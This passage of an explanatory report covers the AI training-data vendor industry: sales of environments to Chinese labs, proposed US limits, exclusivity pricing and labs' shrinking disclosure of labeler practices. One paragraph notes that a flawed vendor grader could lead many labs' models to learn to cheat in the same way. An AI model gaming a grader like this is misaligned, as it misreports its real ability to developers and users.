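Evidence that the purchases improved Chinese models is suggestive at best. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold training environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments did much to improve the labs' models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Mercor reports that it trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks written by specialists, and that the share of 480 separate test tasks the model solved on the first try rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. This shows that Mercor's tasks can improve a Chinese model, but Mercor doesn't mention any purchase by Alibaba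 in its guide.

Labs can share a supplier for years without adopting the same methods. OpenAI and Anthropic both used Surge and Upwork in 2021 and 2022, yet each wrote its own instructions, and only Anthropic developed Constitutional AI.

Ready-made environments are more likely to make models alike, because the vendor writes both the tasks and the grader. If the grader has an exploitable flaw, every lab that buys the environment may train its model to cheat in the same way. A lab can avoid this by testing the grader or paying for an environment of its own.

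Invisible Technologies, which sells training environments, argues that an environment gives a lab no advantage if any competitor can license it. Exclusive rights cost four to five times the ordinary price. But a vendor would earn about as much by selling the same environment to four or five labs, and most of the industry's money comes from about five companies, so the higher price may only compensate the vendor for the customers it has to turn away. For safety work, a lab might not want exclusivity, because an environment that reliably taught models not to deceive their users would do more good if every lab trained on it.

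Some American politicians and lawyers want to restrict vendors' sales to Chinese labs. Representative Michael McCaul argues that vendors should have to choose between government contracts and customers the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies, as King reports in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026). Dagher proposes banning direct sales to listed Chinese developers and requiring vendors to find out who owns any other customer and what it will train with the data. Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that such limits would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. Scale turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but its competitors kept selling to Chinese labs.

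### What labs no longer publish

In 2022 anyone could read where OpenAI and Anthropic found their labelers, how old those labelers were and how often they agreed with researchers. Chalkidis put the same ten questions to each developer's public documents, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025, and found that the later ones answer far fewer of them:

| | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, GPT-4 onward | Anthropic, 2022 | Anthropic, Claude 3 and 4 |
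|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labelers | Upwork and Scale | Not given | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | "Several data work platforms" |
| Labelers' backgrounds | Survey results | Not given | Survey results | Not given |
| Amount of feedback | Number of prompts | Not given | About 160,000 published comparisons | Not given |
| What labelers do | Described in detail | Described briefly for GPT-4 | Described in detail | Listed in general terms |

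Google was never as open. Its first Gemini report, from 2023, doesn't name any vendors or give the number of comparisons. In it, Google states that its data collection follows its own best practices, based on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. A reader can't tell from this what the labelers were told, how Google chose them or how often they disagreed.

Part of the change may be innocent. Chalkidis notes that as a model family matures, its documents contain less introduction to the training process and more about test results and new abilities. A lab that has already described its method may see little reason to describe it again. But the labs have changed vendors, tasks and types of labelers since 2022, so the old descriptions are out of date. Competition is another likely reason, since rivals would learn where to buy similar data if a lab named its vendor.

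The labs' silence leaves vendors and journalists as the main sources on who supplies them. Outside researchers also lack the agreement rates they would need to tell whether today's experts are more consistent than the contractors of 2020, and they can't work out how much a model depends on human judgment without knowing the number of comparisons.

Even if a lab named its vendors, readers might not know how much of the work people did, because vendors now use leading AI models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts. Dagher reports that Mercor, which built its business on human experts, spends more on tokens (the units AI companies charge by for model use) than on its own employees.
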